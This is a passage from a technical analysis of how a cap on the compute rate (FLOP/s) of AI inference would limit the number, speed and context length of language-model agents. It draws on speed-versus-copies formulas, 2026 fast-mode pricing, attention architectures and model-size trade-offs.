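| 100 | 5 million | 5 million |
| 400 | 1.25 million | 625,000 |
| 2,500 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

If the rule held at any speed, an operator under a rated cap could still run thousands of agents at a hundred times ordinary speed.

### Where the trade ends

The rule leaves out communication delay. Steinhardt acknowledged that delay would eventually become the bottleneck, and this seems to happen early, based on his numbers. For a cluster of A100 chips, he expected each multiplication to take 4 to 5 microseconds in practice, including about 1.5 microseconds of delay. Even if smaller blocks cut the rest of that time to zero, the stream would run only about three times as fast.

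Erdil replies that the delay also grows as the operator adds chips, which is why each model has a top speed. Steinhardt estimated that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take 0.7 milliseconds per pass, or about 1,400 tokens per second. Erdil's simple formula gives Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, a maximum of 234 tokens per second on newer chips.

The same formula shows what top speed costs. At the best number of chips, exchanging results takes about twice as long as reading the weights, so the chips spend a third of the time reading. With a batch at the critical size, the arithmetic takes exactly as long as the reading. The arithmetic units are therefore busy for about a third of the time, and a token at top speed costs about three times the minimum:

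cost per token at top speed ≈ 3 × 2N/C

Here 2N/C is the chip time that a token would take if no arithmetic were wasted.

A rated cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 100,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision, each group of chips that shares a copy of Llama 3 70B can serve about 300 streams before the arithmetic slows them down. For three group sizes, the formula gives:

| Chips per group | Tokens per second per stream | Streams under a rated cap | Streams under an achieved cap |
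|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 | 7.6 million | 8.1 million |
| 8 | 153 | 3.8 million | 4.7 million |
| 26 | 234 | 1.2 million | 3.1 million |

Under the rated cap, going from 88 to 153 tokens per second halves the number of copies, a slightly better tradeoff than Steinhardt's rule predicts. Going from 153 to 234 is a proportionally smaller gain in speed but removes more than two thirds of the remaining copies. Giving up more copies can't raise the speed above 234 tokens per second.

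An operator could also run a single stream on each group of 26 chips. The cap would then allow only about 3,800 streams, and according to the simple formula each would run no faster than one of the 1.2 million.

### Why real cost curves are wider

In practice, the cost per token varies by far more than a factor of three between slow and fast service. Erdil calls the factor of three unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that the links between chips can carry unlimited data. Real links take longer when the batch is larger, because the chips exchange results for every stream in it. For a model of typical width with 100 streams per chip, he calculates that this can add about 16 microseconds to each exchange. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token, so the extra time could exceed the 4.3 milliseconds that the simple formula allows for the whole token.

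An operator who wants speed therefore runs a smaller batch, and more of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused. Erdil's full model includes this effect and the fixed delays of real chips. Among its efficient setups for Llama 3 70B, one uses 8 chips to serve 127 streams at 69 tokens per second, and another uses 13 chips to serve 136 streams at 83. Under the rated cap, the first setup allows 1.6 million streams and the second about 1 million, so running each copy 20% faster reduces the number of copies by about a third. The simple formula would give 7.6 million streams at a slightly higher speed than either setup.

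With 8-bit weights, moving the full model from an efficient setup to its maximum speed makes each stream about 50% faster but cuts the number of copies by 99.7%. In the efficient setup, 7 chips serve 109 streams at 99 tokens per second each, which allows 1.6 million streams under the cap. The maximum speed is 152 tokens per second, which takes 24 chips for a single stream and allows about 4,200 streams. Few operators would go that far, since a small batch would presumably run almost as fast as a single stream.

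Mixture-of-experts models waste even more arithmetic because they need much larger batches to keep the chips busy. In Erdil's efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 37 billion active parameters, 54 chips serve 247 streams at 116 tokens per second each. A cap on the chips' rated compute rate would allow about 460,000 such streams. A cap on the achieved rate would allow more than 7 million, even if drafting increased the arithmetic by half, so for this model the choice of which rate to cap matters more than a tenfold change in the cap.

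Erdil also estimated how much customers value speed. He assumed that a token's value rises with some power of the speed at which it arrives, and that providers choose the setup with the most value per dollar. A power of about 3 made his model fit the services on sale in 2024. If that power is right, 1% more speed would have raised those providers' cost per token by about 3%. The faster stream would also produce 1% more tokens per second, so it would need about 4% more hardware, compared with 1.5% under Steinhardt's rule.

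### What developers charge for speed

In 2026 the large developers sold the same models at several speeds, and their prices roughly indicate how many copies of a current model must be given up to make one faster. Anthropic's developer page *Fast mode* describes output up to 2.5 times the standard speed from the same model "with a faster inference configuration". mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* (2026) attributes such tiers to smaller batches and higher priority on the chips. This explanation fits the theory, but it comes from an outsider.

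Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 at $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, it charged $50, twice the standard price of $25 listed in *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. Fast mode in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, offered a smaller speedup. According to OpenAI's *Speed*, it ran 1.5 times as fast and used credits at 2.5 times the standard rate for GPT-5.5 and twice the standard rate for GPT-5.4.

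A fast stream costs more per token and also writes more tokens per second. Multiplying the two factors gives the number of ordinary streams that an operator could run for the price of one fast stream:

| Model | Speed | Price per token | Ordinary streams for the price of one fast stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5× | 6× | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.5× | 2× | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5× | 2.5× | 3.75 |
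| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 1.5× | 2× | 3 |

Steinhardt's rule predicts that one stream sped up 2.5 times displaces about 4 ordinary streams, and one sped up 1.5 times displaces 1.8. All four prices are higher than the rule predicts but lower than Erdil's estimate for 2024 would imply. Under an achieved cap, the operator would give up only 2.5 or 1.5 ordinary streams for these speedups, before counting any rejected drafts.

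By November, charging double for faster output had become common. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-6 Astra at $100 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $50. It advertises speeds up to 2.5 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure for Astra.

These prices are weak evidence about hardware because they include a profit margin and the speeds are maximums that the sellers advertise. Anthropic cut the price of a 2.5-fold speedup by two thirds between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but the price lists don't show whether the service became cheaper to run or Anthropic accepted a smaller margin. Independent tests of speed are small. WorkOS, a software company, ran one programming task four times each on OpenAI's priority tier, since renamed Fast mode, and its standard tier. The median time was 1,052 seconds on the priority tier and 1,544 seconds on the standard tier,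 a speedup of 1.47.

The trade-off is harder to infer from prices for the fastest tier. OpenAI charges $300 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra in Ultrafast mode, six times the standard price. If Astra gains as much speed as GPT-5.6 Sol did, up to 14-fold, one Ultrafast stream costs as much as up to 84 standard ones. Steinhardt's rule would give about 52 for a 14-fold speedup. But OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode on Cerebras hardware, so part of the price difference may come from the different chips. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges three times the standard price for Ultrafast mode until the end of February 2027 and six times after that, which suggests that it bases the price on business strategy as much as on cost.

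OpenAI charges half the standard price for GPT-6 Astra in Batch mode, which is meant for work that can wait. Part of the discount is probably for flexible timing rather than slower generation. As mlechner points out, a provider has to own enough chips for its busiest hours, and batch jobs can use those chips in quiet hours. A rated cap would count idle chips the same as busy ones, so an operator whose agents can work at any hour would get more out of the same allowance than one whose customers all arrive in the afternoon.

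### Reading costs as much arithmetic as writing

An agent also reads instructions, files, web pages and the output of its tools. Reading takes about as much arithmetic per token as writing, but it wastes much less of the chips' capacity because the input tokens are processed in parallel. An input of 2,000 tokens works like a batch of 2,000 streams, well above the critical batch size of 300 for an H100. A single agent can therefore keep the arithmetic units busy alone while it reads.

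Erdil expects utilization of 50% or more for reading, compared with about 17% for writing in one of his setups for Llama 3 70B. Reading a token should then cost about a third as much as writing one, which matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-6 Astra charges a fifth as much for input as for output, $10 per million tokens compared with $50. This ratio could plausibly reflect hardware costs too, since Erdil estimates that utilization is three to five times higher for reading than for writing in services at practical speeds.

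A single agent can use far more compute per second when reading than when writing, but the cap would not noticeably slow its reading. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, reading a million tokens takes 2×10^17 FLOP, leaving aside the context term. At the full 10^20 FLOP/s, that takes 2 milliseconds.

Reading greatly reduces the number of agents that fit under the cap. For example, an agent might work in 50 steps, reading 2,000 new tokens of tool output and writing 200 tokens in each. Over the task, it would read 100,000 tokens and write 10,000. At 100 tokens per second, the writing would take 100 seconds. If reading and tools took no time, the agent would process an average of 1,100 tokens per second, which requires 2.2×10^14 FLOP/s. A cap on the achieved rate would allow about 450,000 of these agents, compared with 5 million that only write. Any time spent waiting for tools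 lowers the average, so more agents fit.

A rated cap restricts reading less than a cap on the achieved rate does. If reading a token takes a third as much chip time as writing one, reading ten tokens for each one written multiplies the agent's chip use by about 4.3, not 11. A cap on the achieved rate therefore favors agents that write a lot and read little, such as one working through a mathematical proof, over agents that search large collections of documents.

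These figures assume that the operator stores the KV cache between steps. Otherwise, the model would have to reprocess the entire conversation at each step, so the agent would read about 2.8 million tokens over the task instead of 100,000 and do about 25 times as much arithmetic in total. Developers pass on part of this saving to customers. For example, GPT-6 Astra's cached input costs $1 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of new input.

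Switching an agent to a faster service partway through a task can lose that saving. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, its programming tool, says that fast and standard service keep separate caches, so a customer who first turns on fast mode mid-conversation pays for the entire context again as new input. If the invented agent switched just before its last step, it would have to read about 108,000 tokens again, nearly doubling the arithmetic for the whole task. The page for developers adds that fast mode mainly speeds up writing, not the wait for the first token. Fast mode raises the price of input as well as output, so an agent that mostly reads pays the higher rate on all its tokens but gets the extra speed on only a few.

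## How much does a long context add to the cost of each token?

With 100,000 tokens of context, Llama 3 70B performs nearly three times as many operations per token as it does at the start of a text. The extra operations come from attention, the step in which the model compares the new token with every earlier one. Attention also uses memory, which usually runs out long before arithmetic capacity does. A cap on FLOP/s therefore limits the extra operations but not the memory, and newer designs need far fewer of those operations.

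### Comparing each token with all the others

In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's query by the key of each earlier token, which gives a relevance score. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, weighted by their scores. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries.

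If each list has d numbers, scoring one earlier token takes 2d FLOP and adding its value takes another 2d. For the whole model, Erdil gives:

attention FLOP per token = 4 × layers × heads × head size × context length

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads of 128 numbers, so for each new token, attention takes about 2.6 million FLOP per earlier token. The weights take 1.4×10^11 FLOP per new token, however long the context is. Attention takes as much compute as the weights when the context reaches about 53,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the total is 4.0×10^11 FLOP per new token, or 2.9 times what the weights take alone.

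In a chain of D tokens that starts from an empty context, the average token has D/2 tokens before it. The whole chain takes:

total FLOP = 2ND + aD²/2

N is the number of active parameters and a is the attention FLOP per earlier token. Doubling the length of the chain doubles the compute used by the weights but quadruples the compute used by attention.

One chain of 100,000 tokens needs 1.4×10^16 FLOP for the weights and 1.3×10^16 for attention, about 2.7×10^16 in total. Ten chains of 10,000 tokens contain the same amount of text and need the same FLOP for the weights, but only 1.3×10^15 for attention, for a total of about 1.5×10^16. The single long chain therefore uses 77% more arithmetic. The gap widens quickly with length, and a chain of a million tokens would use more than nine times as much arithmetic as a hundred chains of 10,000.

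The same formula applies to processing a prompt. A prompt of a million tokens would take Llama 3 70B about 1.5×10^18 FLOP, ten times the compute needed for the weights alone. At the full 10^20 FLOP/s, that would still take only 15 milliseconds.

### Memory runs out first

The KV cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Its size for one stream is:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × context length

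The 2 stands for one key and one value. In Llama 3 70B, the 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. At 16-bit precision, the keys and values for each token take up about 330 kilobytes, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model's weights.

All the streams in a batch use the same weights, but each has its own cache. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, which leaves 500 for caches after loading the weights, enough for 15 streams with 100,000 tokens each. By Erdil's simple formula, the same chips could serve 300 streams with short contexts at 153 tokens per second. With 15 long streams, the chips have to read about 630 gigabytes of weights and caches in each pass. That takes 24 milliseconds, so each stream slows to about 40 tokens per second.

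The eight chips' output falls from about 46,000 tokens per second to 600. Each token therefore takes 77 times as much chip time, although it needs only 2.9 times as many operations. The arithmetic units are busy about 3% of the time. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the achieved rate would allow 6.2 million of these streams, but the operator would need 3.3 million H100s to run them. The same cap on rated capacity would allow 100,000 H100s, which could run about 190,000 streams.

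Each stream in a batch has its own cache to read, so a larger batch does not reduce the cache reading per token. Llama 3 70B performs 8 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads, while an H100 could perform about 300 in the time it takes to read that byte.

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that includes this waiting time. It converts memory reads into the arithmetic the chip could have done in that time, and adds this to the actual arithmetic. By this measure, for Llama 3 70B on H100s, a token at 100,000 tokens of context takes about 74 times as much compute as one at the start, close to the figure for chip time above.

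The problem is worse for small models, whose caches are large relative to their weights. Sadhukhan and colleagues cite Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its weights take up 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. Qwen3-32B has more than fifty times as many parameters, but its cache for the same context takes up only 8 gigabytes. Switching to a smaller model therefore reduces memory use by a much smaller factor than it reduces arithmetic.

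A long context adds less to the cache when streams start from the same prompt, because they can share that part of it. A hundred agents with the same long instructions need to store the cache for them only once. A long context also does little to slow an agent that has its chips to itself. A single stream with 100,000 tokens of context on eight H100s would still run at about 130 tokens per second, compared with 153 at short context. The memory that long contexts use mostly reduces the number of copies that can run at once, as higher speed does.

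### Storing less for each token

The attention heads in Llama 3 70B share keys and values, which reduces the cache for 100,000 tokens from 262 gigabytes to 33. The cache's size is proportional to the number of separate sets of keys and values, according to a comparison of designs in the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026). Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because each of the 64 queries still has to be multiplied by a key for every earlier token.

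Latent attention, designed by DeepSeek, stores even less but needs more arithmetic. For each token, the chips store one compressed list of numbers, the latent vector, in place of the keys and values of all the heads. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that this vector has 576 numbers per layer in two Kimi models, including a part that records the token's position. Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 numbers per layer.

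To save time, the model compares each query directly with the latent vectors instead of rebuilding the keys. But a latent vector is longer than a key. In DeepSeek-V3, it has 512 numbers, compared with 128 for an ordinary head, so Erdil estimates that latent attention takes four times as much arithmetic as ordinary attention.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers of 128 heads, so attention takes about 16 million FLOP for each earlier token, six times as many as in Llama 3 70B. Because it has only 37 billion active parameters, it uses more compute on attention than on its weights once the context exceeds about 5,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, it needs about 1.7×10^12 FLOP per token, 23 times as many as the weights alone require.

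On real chips, this is usually a good trade. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 230 FLOP for each byte of cache, so it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle while data is read from memory. Erdil expects arithmetic, rather than memory, to limit such models at long contexts. Under a cap on the achieved rate, however, the extra operations would count in full, and an operator with plenty of memory would do better with ordinary shared heads. The cap would therefore push developers towards designs that use more memory and less arithmetic than those that suit current hardware.

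A developer can limit the extra compute of compressed attention to the writing stage. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, used ordinary attention heads to read a prompt and switched to the compressed form only to write its output.

### Attending to only part of the context

DeepSeek-V3.2 combines latent attention with sparse attention. In each layer, a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token, using few heads and low-precision numbers, and the model then applies full attention to only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. This second step takes the same amount of arithmetic after 10,000 tokens as after a million. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so total arithmetic per token keeps growing with context, but much more slowly than it would with full attention to every token. If the indexer has the same dimensions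 as the one in DeepSeek's next model, V4, it takes a sixteenth as much arithmetic per earlier token as full latent attention does.

DeepSeek made V3.2 by training an existing model further, and sparse attention was the only change to the architecture, so comparing the two models is a good test of whether sparse attention reduces accuracy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that an experimental version showed no substantial loss on short or long tasks. The two models scored about the same in blind votes by users, and the sparse one scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. This is fairly strong evidence, although the sparse model was also trained on more than 900 billion additional tokens, which could have hidden a small loss. The model accepts at most 128,000 tokens, so the result does not extend to longer contexts.

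Sparse attention reduces how much cache the chips read, but not how much they store, because the model may need any token later. DeepSeek-V4 also shrinks the stored cache. Some of its layers merge every four tokens into one entry and attend only to the most relevant entries (1,024 in the larger version, V4-Pro). The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged to preserve the detail of recent text.

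*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 7% of its cache. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, puts the V4 cache at 9.62 gibibytes per stream at 16-bit precision, versus an estimated 83.9 gibibytes for a model built like V3.2. DeepSeek stores most of the cached numbers in 8 bits, which nearly halves the 9.62 gibibytes.

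This table gives the approximate FLOP per token for four models, calculated from their dimensions on the assumption that V3.2 and V4 have indexers of the same size. The cache sizes are for 16-bit numbers.

| Model | Weights alone | With 100,000 tokens | With 1 million tokens | Cache at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (shared heads) | 1.4×10^11 | 4.0×10^11 | 2.8×10^12 | 330 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (latent) | 7.4×10^10 | 1.7×10^12 | 1.6×10^13 | 70 GB |
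| DeepSeek-V3.2 (latent and sparse) | 7.4×10^10 | 2.1×10^11 | 1.1×10^12 | 90 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (merged and sparse) | 9.8×10^10 | 1.3×10^11 | 2.9×10^11 | 10 GB |

A million tokens of context triples the compute V4-Pro needs for each token, about the same increase as Llama 3 70B has at a tenth of that length. Only V4-Pro accepts a million tokens, so the other models' figures for that length are hypothetical. The compute count reproduces DeepSeek's figure of 27%, which suggests it is roughly right.

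The figures also depend on how the law counts low-precision arithmetic. At a million tokens, about 40% of V4-Pro's operations are 4-bit operations in its indexer. DeepSeek's own 27% figure is measured in equivalent 8-bit operations. A law that counted every operation equally would treat the indexer's 4-bit operations the same as higher-precision ones that take a chip several times as long.

Accuracy at these lengths is less certain. In DeepSeek's tests, V4 retrieved information from its context reliably up to 128,000 tokens and less reliably beyond that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on a retrieval test called MRCR, above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 but below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. On CorpusQA, which *DeepSeek-V4* describes as closer to real use, the three models ranked in the same order and all scored lower. These tests compare whole models with different training,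 so they can't show how much the merging itself reduces accuracy.

### Replacing the record with a fixed-size state

A linear attention layer stores information about the text in a table of numbers, called the state, rather than keeping a record of each token. The state stays the same size however long the text becomes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a version called Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer looks up what the state holds under the token's key, compares it with the token's value and writes the difference into the state. Older content gradually fades. Because the state has a fixed size, neither the arithmetic nor the memory needed to process each new token grows with the context.

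The drawback of linear attention is that the model can't go back to the exact text. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* points out that older information weakens with each new token, which makes it hard to tell how much of the context the model can still use. Developers therefore tend to combine linear layers with some that use full attention. The AliceAI model has three linear layers for each full one. Its developers found that Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points over an earlier linear method, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. This shows how much the choice of linear method matters, but not how much performance is lost by not using full attention in every layer.

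Linear attention can save a great deal of memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calculates that Kimi K3, which has 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers, needs a cache of about 24 gibibytes at a million tokens. A model of the same depth and width with only full attention would need 2.5 tebibytes, about 107 times as much. The calculation assumes two sizes that Kimi K3's developer did not publish. Below about 8,000 tokens, the linear layers' fixed states take up more memory than the cache of the 24 full-attention layers, so the design helps only with longer texts.

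Most of that saving comes from latent attention, which makes the cache about 28 times smaller in the 24 layers that still have one. Using linear layers for the other 69 of the 93 removes their cache, which accounts for a factor of slightly less than four. If latent attention quadruples the arithmetic in the 24 layers, as it does in DeepSeek-V3, they need about as many operations per earlier token as 93 ordinary layers would. A model like this could therefore cut its cache by 99% and still use about as many FLOP per token at long contexts as one with ordinary attention throughout.

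### Dropping old text

An agent can also keep its context short by summarising what it has done, or by deleting old text and starting again. For Llama 3 70B, a chain of a million tokens would take about 1.5×10^18 FLOP. If the model stopped every 100,000 tokens, wrote a 5,000-token summary and continued from that alone, the same amount of work would take about 3×10^17 FLOP, a fifth as much. Total arithmetic then grows in proportion to the length of the work, rather than with its square.

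*DeepSeek-V3.2* tested what happens to accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark in which an agent searches the web for facts that are hard to find. At least a fifth of the tasks needed more than the model's 128,000 tokens. Without any way to free up space, the agent scored 51.4. DeepSeek then tried several methods, each of which took effect when the agent had used 80% of its context:

- The agent summarised its work and started again from the summary. This raised the score to 60.2, with an average of 364 steps per task, but DeepSeek considered it inefficient.
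- The software deleted the entire history of tool calls and let the agent start again. The score rose to 67.6, and DeepSeek found this method both efficient and easy to extend.

Surprisingly, deleting the whole context worked better than summarising it. A summary may keep an agent on a line of search that has already failed, while an empty context lets it try something new. Web search also suits deletion because the agent can find a lost page again. Deletion would probably do more harm in a long proof or a large program, where later steps depend more on earlier ones.

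Dropping text from the context reduces the compute spent on attention, but it can easily use more compute than it saves if the agent has to redo the work. An earlier DeepSeek model discarded its reasoning whenever a new message arrived. When DeepSeek tried the same approach with tools, the model had to reason through the whole problem again after each tool call. V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning until the user sends a new message.

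Some agents keep notes in a file, so they can drop a passage from the context and read it again when they need it. This saves arithmetic only if the agent can do without the passage for long enough. Reading a token again takes 2*N* FLOP, while keeping it in the context takes *a* FLOP for every new token, so the two are equal after 2*N*/*a* new tokens. For Llama 3 70B this is 53,000 tokens, which is also the context length at which attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights. For V4-Pro, it is about 500,000. An agent that needs the passage again sooner uses less arithmetic by keeping it, though dropping it frees memory immediately.

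An agent can also hand parts of its work to fresh copies, each with a short briefing. Copies that receive the same briefing can share its cache. But a fresh copy has only the information in the briefing, and one that has to read the whole history first saves very little.

### How much a cap penalises memory

Suppose each stream generates 100 tokens per second under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the achieved rate. Llama 3 70B could run 7.1 million streams with short contexts, but only 2.5 million with 100,000 tokens of context each, or 65% fewer. V4-Pro could run 10 million streams with short contexts and 7.9 million with 100,000 tokens of context each, or 23% fewer. Even with a million tokens of context each, it could run 3.4 million streams. The cap would still discourage long contexts, but much less for a model designed in 2026 than for one designed in 2024.

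No realistic context length would bring a single agent near the cap. DeepSeek-V3 needs by far the most compute per token of the four models at long contexts, but with a million tokens of context and a speed of 100 tokens per second, it would use only 1.6×10^15 FLOP/s, about 1/60,000 of the cap.

A cap on rated capacity penalises memory use more heavily, but only if the kind of chip stays the same. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Eight H200s could hold 30 streams of Llama 3 70B with 100,000 tokens each, twice as many as eight H100s with the same rated capacity.

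Neither kind of cap limits what an operator keeps in storage. DeepSeek already saves V4's merged entries on disk so that the model does not have to reprocess the same text for a later request. An agent waiting for a tool or its next task could leave its memory on disk and use no FLOP/s. An operator could therefore maintain far more agents with long memories than the cap would let it run at once.

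## Which model size gets the most capability out of a fixed rate?

Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a model with 10 billion active parameters can generate a hundred times as much text as one with a trillion. But the smaller model usually needs more tokens to do the same job, and the best size depends on how many more. If contexts are short, a model a tenth the size is the better choice whenever it needs fewer than ten times as many tokens.

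The operator's problem can be written as:

choose N, T and S to maximise performance, subject to S × v × 2N ≤ 10^20

N is the number of active parameters, T the tokens per answer, S the number of streams and v the tokens per second in each stream. The context term is left out. T does not appear in the constraint, but it determines how many answers the operator gets:

answers per second = S × v ÷ T, which is at most 10^20 ÷ (2N × T)

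| Active parameters | FLOP per token | Total tokens per second | Streams at 100 tokens per second | Tokens per answer at 1 million answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2×10^10 | 5 billion | 50 million | 5,000 |
| 100 billion | 2×10^11 | 500 million | 5 million | 500 |
| 1 trillion | 2×10^12 | 50 million | 500,000 | 50 |

An operator answering a million questions per second could let the smallest model reason for several pages per question, while the largest would have to answer in a sentence or two. An operator with a thousand problems has 10^17 FLOP/s for each. That is far more than a single stream of any of these models can use, so the operator could run the most capable one.

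### Training a small model for longer

A small model can make up for some of its size with more training. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla law, to several hundred training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND FLOP. The usual rule drawn from this work is that a given amount of training compute gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

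Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. For a fixed loss, they looked for the model that minimises training and inference compute together:

total FLOP = 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

If a developer expects a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead reduces total compute by 17%. For a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the best replacement has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data, and it reduces total compute by 28%.

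A rate cap doesn't count training compute, so it gives developers a reason to train smaller models for longer. The table uses the Chinchilla law to estimate how much training smaller models would need to match the loss of a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Tokens per second under the cap | Training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 15 billion | 2× | 2.4× | 1.2× |
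| 7.5 billion | 4× | 12× | 2.9× |
| 5 billion | 6× | about 70× | about 12× |

Halving the model takes little extra training compute, but each further reduction takes much more. The law predicts that below about 3 billion parameters, no amount of data would make up for the smaller size.

The bottom rows are probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. Loss kept falling even at the highest ratios. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated how much extra data would help at extreme ones.

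Developers already train small models well beyond the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Distillation is another way to improve a small model. The developer trains the small model to imitate a larger model's outputs, so the larger model uses its compute before the cap applies. The small model usually keeps only part of the larger one's advantage. In 2021, Fedus and colleagues distilled Google's Switch Transformer into a model with about 1% of its parameters. The small model kept roughly 30% of the large one's gain over an ordinary model the size of the small one.

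### Using the saving for more tokens

Small models can also improve by writing more. *Exstill* reports that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions when it reasons before answering and 41.7 when it doesn't.

*Exstill* (2026), a design for a chip that runs language models, adds that every leading model now reasons in this way.

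In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested which model size solves the most problems with a fixed number of inference FLOP. They had Pythia models of several sizes write many solutions to each school mathematics problem. A separate model scored the solutions, and the answer with the highest total score was taken as the final answer. At budgets of about 2×10^12 and 2×10^13 FLOP, smaller models made the fewest errors. With more compute, the smaller models stopped improving and larger models overtook them.

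The same pattern appeared with Llemma, a family of language models for mathematics. On harder competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the 34-billion-parameter model with about half the FLOP, and it stayed ahead until it had generated 128 solutions per problem. With a search method that allocates more compute to promising partial solutions, the smaller model beat the larger one at every compute budget tested, but the comparison is uneven because the larger model used only ordinary majority voting.

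Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. The small model could revise its answers or search through possible solutions, while the large one answered once. The total FLOP for training and inference were equal, so the small model could also spend what it had saved in training. For a model M times smaller, its inference compute can grow by a factor of:

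M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens. Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. With M at 14, the small model gets about 258 times its ordinary inference compute when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. Under a rate cap alone, compute saved in training can't be used for inference, so the factor is 14. The closest of the three cases to a rate cap is therefore R at 22.

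In that case, the small model still did better on easy questions, but the larger one did better on hard ones. The paper's best-known result, that a small model can beat one 14 times larger, therefore makes small models look too good under a rate cap. The comparison also limited the larger model to a single short answer, whereas an operator would let it reason for longer. However, the small model had none of the extra training described above, because both models were trained on the same amount of data.

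Extra tokens help most when the small model already has a reasonable chance of solving the problem. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it, and found that simple classifiers using a model's internal activity could predict its final answer earlier in the reasoning when the model was larger. The paper concludes that smaller models need more compute for the same problem, probably because they store less knowledge.

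### Counting memory as well as arithmetic

These inference studies counted only FLOP. Sadhukhan and colleagues showed that the best model size changes when memory reads are counted too. They tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and programming problems. They varied the reasoning length or the number of attempts, and calculated the resources needed on Nvidia's B200 chip.

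One study found that it was better to move to a model with about 14 billion parameters before using more compute for reasoning. Only the 14-billion and 32-billion models gained enough from chains longer than 10,000 tokens to justify the extra compute. For the 1.7-billion and 4-billion models, switching to a larger model became the better use of compute before the chain reached 5,000 tokens. The 14-billion model beat the 4-billion and 8-billion ones even when compute was so limited that it solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Choosing sizes this way reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

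The threshold was the same for repeated attempts, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. It was lower, at 7 billion parameters, for Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Small models do worse by this measure because their KV caches are large relative to their weights. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times as large. The factor is 1.27 for Llama 3 and 1.55 for OPT, an older family from Meta. Total cache reading also grows with the square of the chain's length.

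Suppose the 14-billion-parameter model writes 8,000 tokens. The table shows how many tokens the 4-billion-parameter model can write with the same compute, depending on what is counted.

| What counts as cost | Tokens from the 4-billion model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the weights | about 28,000 |
| All arithmetic, including attention | about 19,000 |
| Arithmetic and memory reads | about 9,000 |

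The last figure comes from Sadhukhan and colleagues. They give 24,000 for the first row, but the ratio of the model sizes implies 28,000. The middle row follows from the dimensions of the two Qwen3 models.

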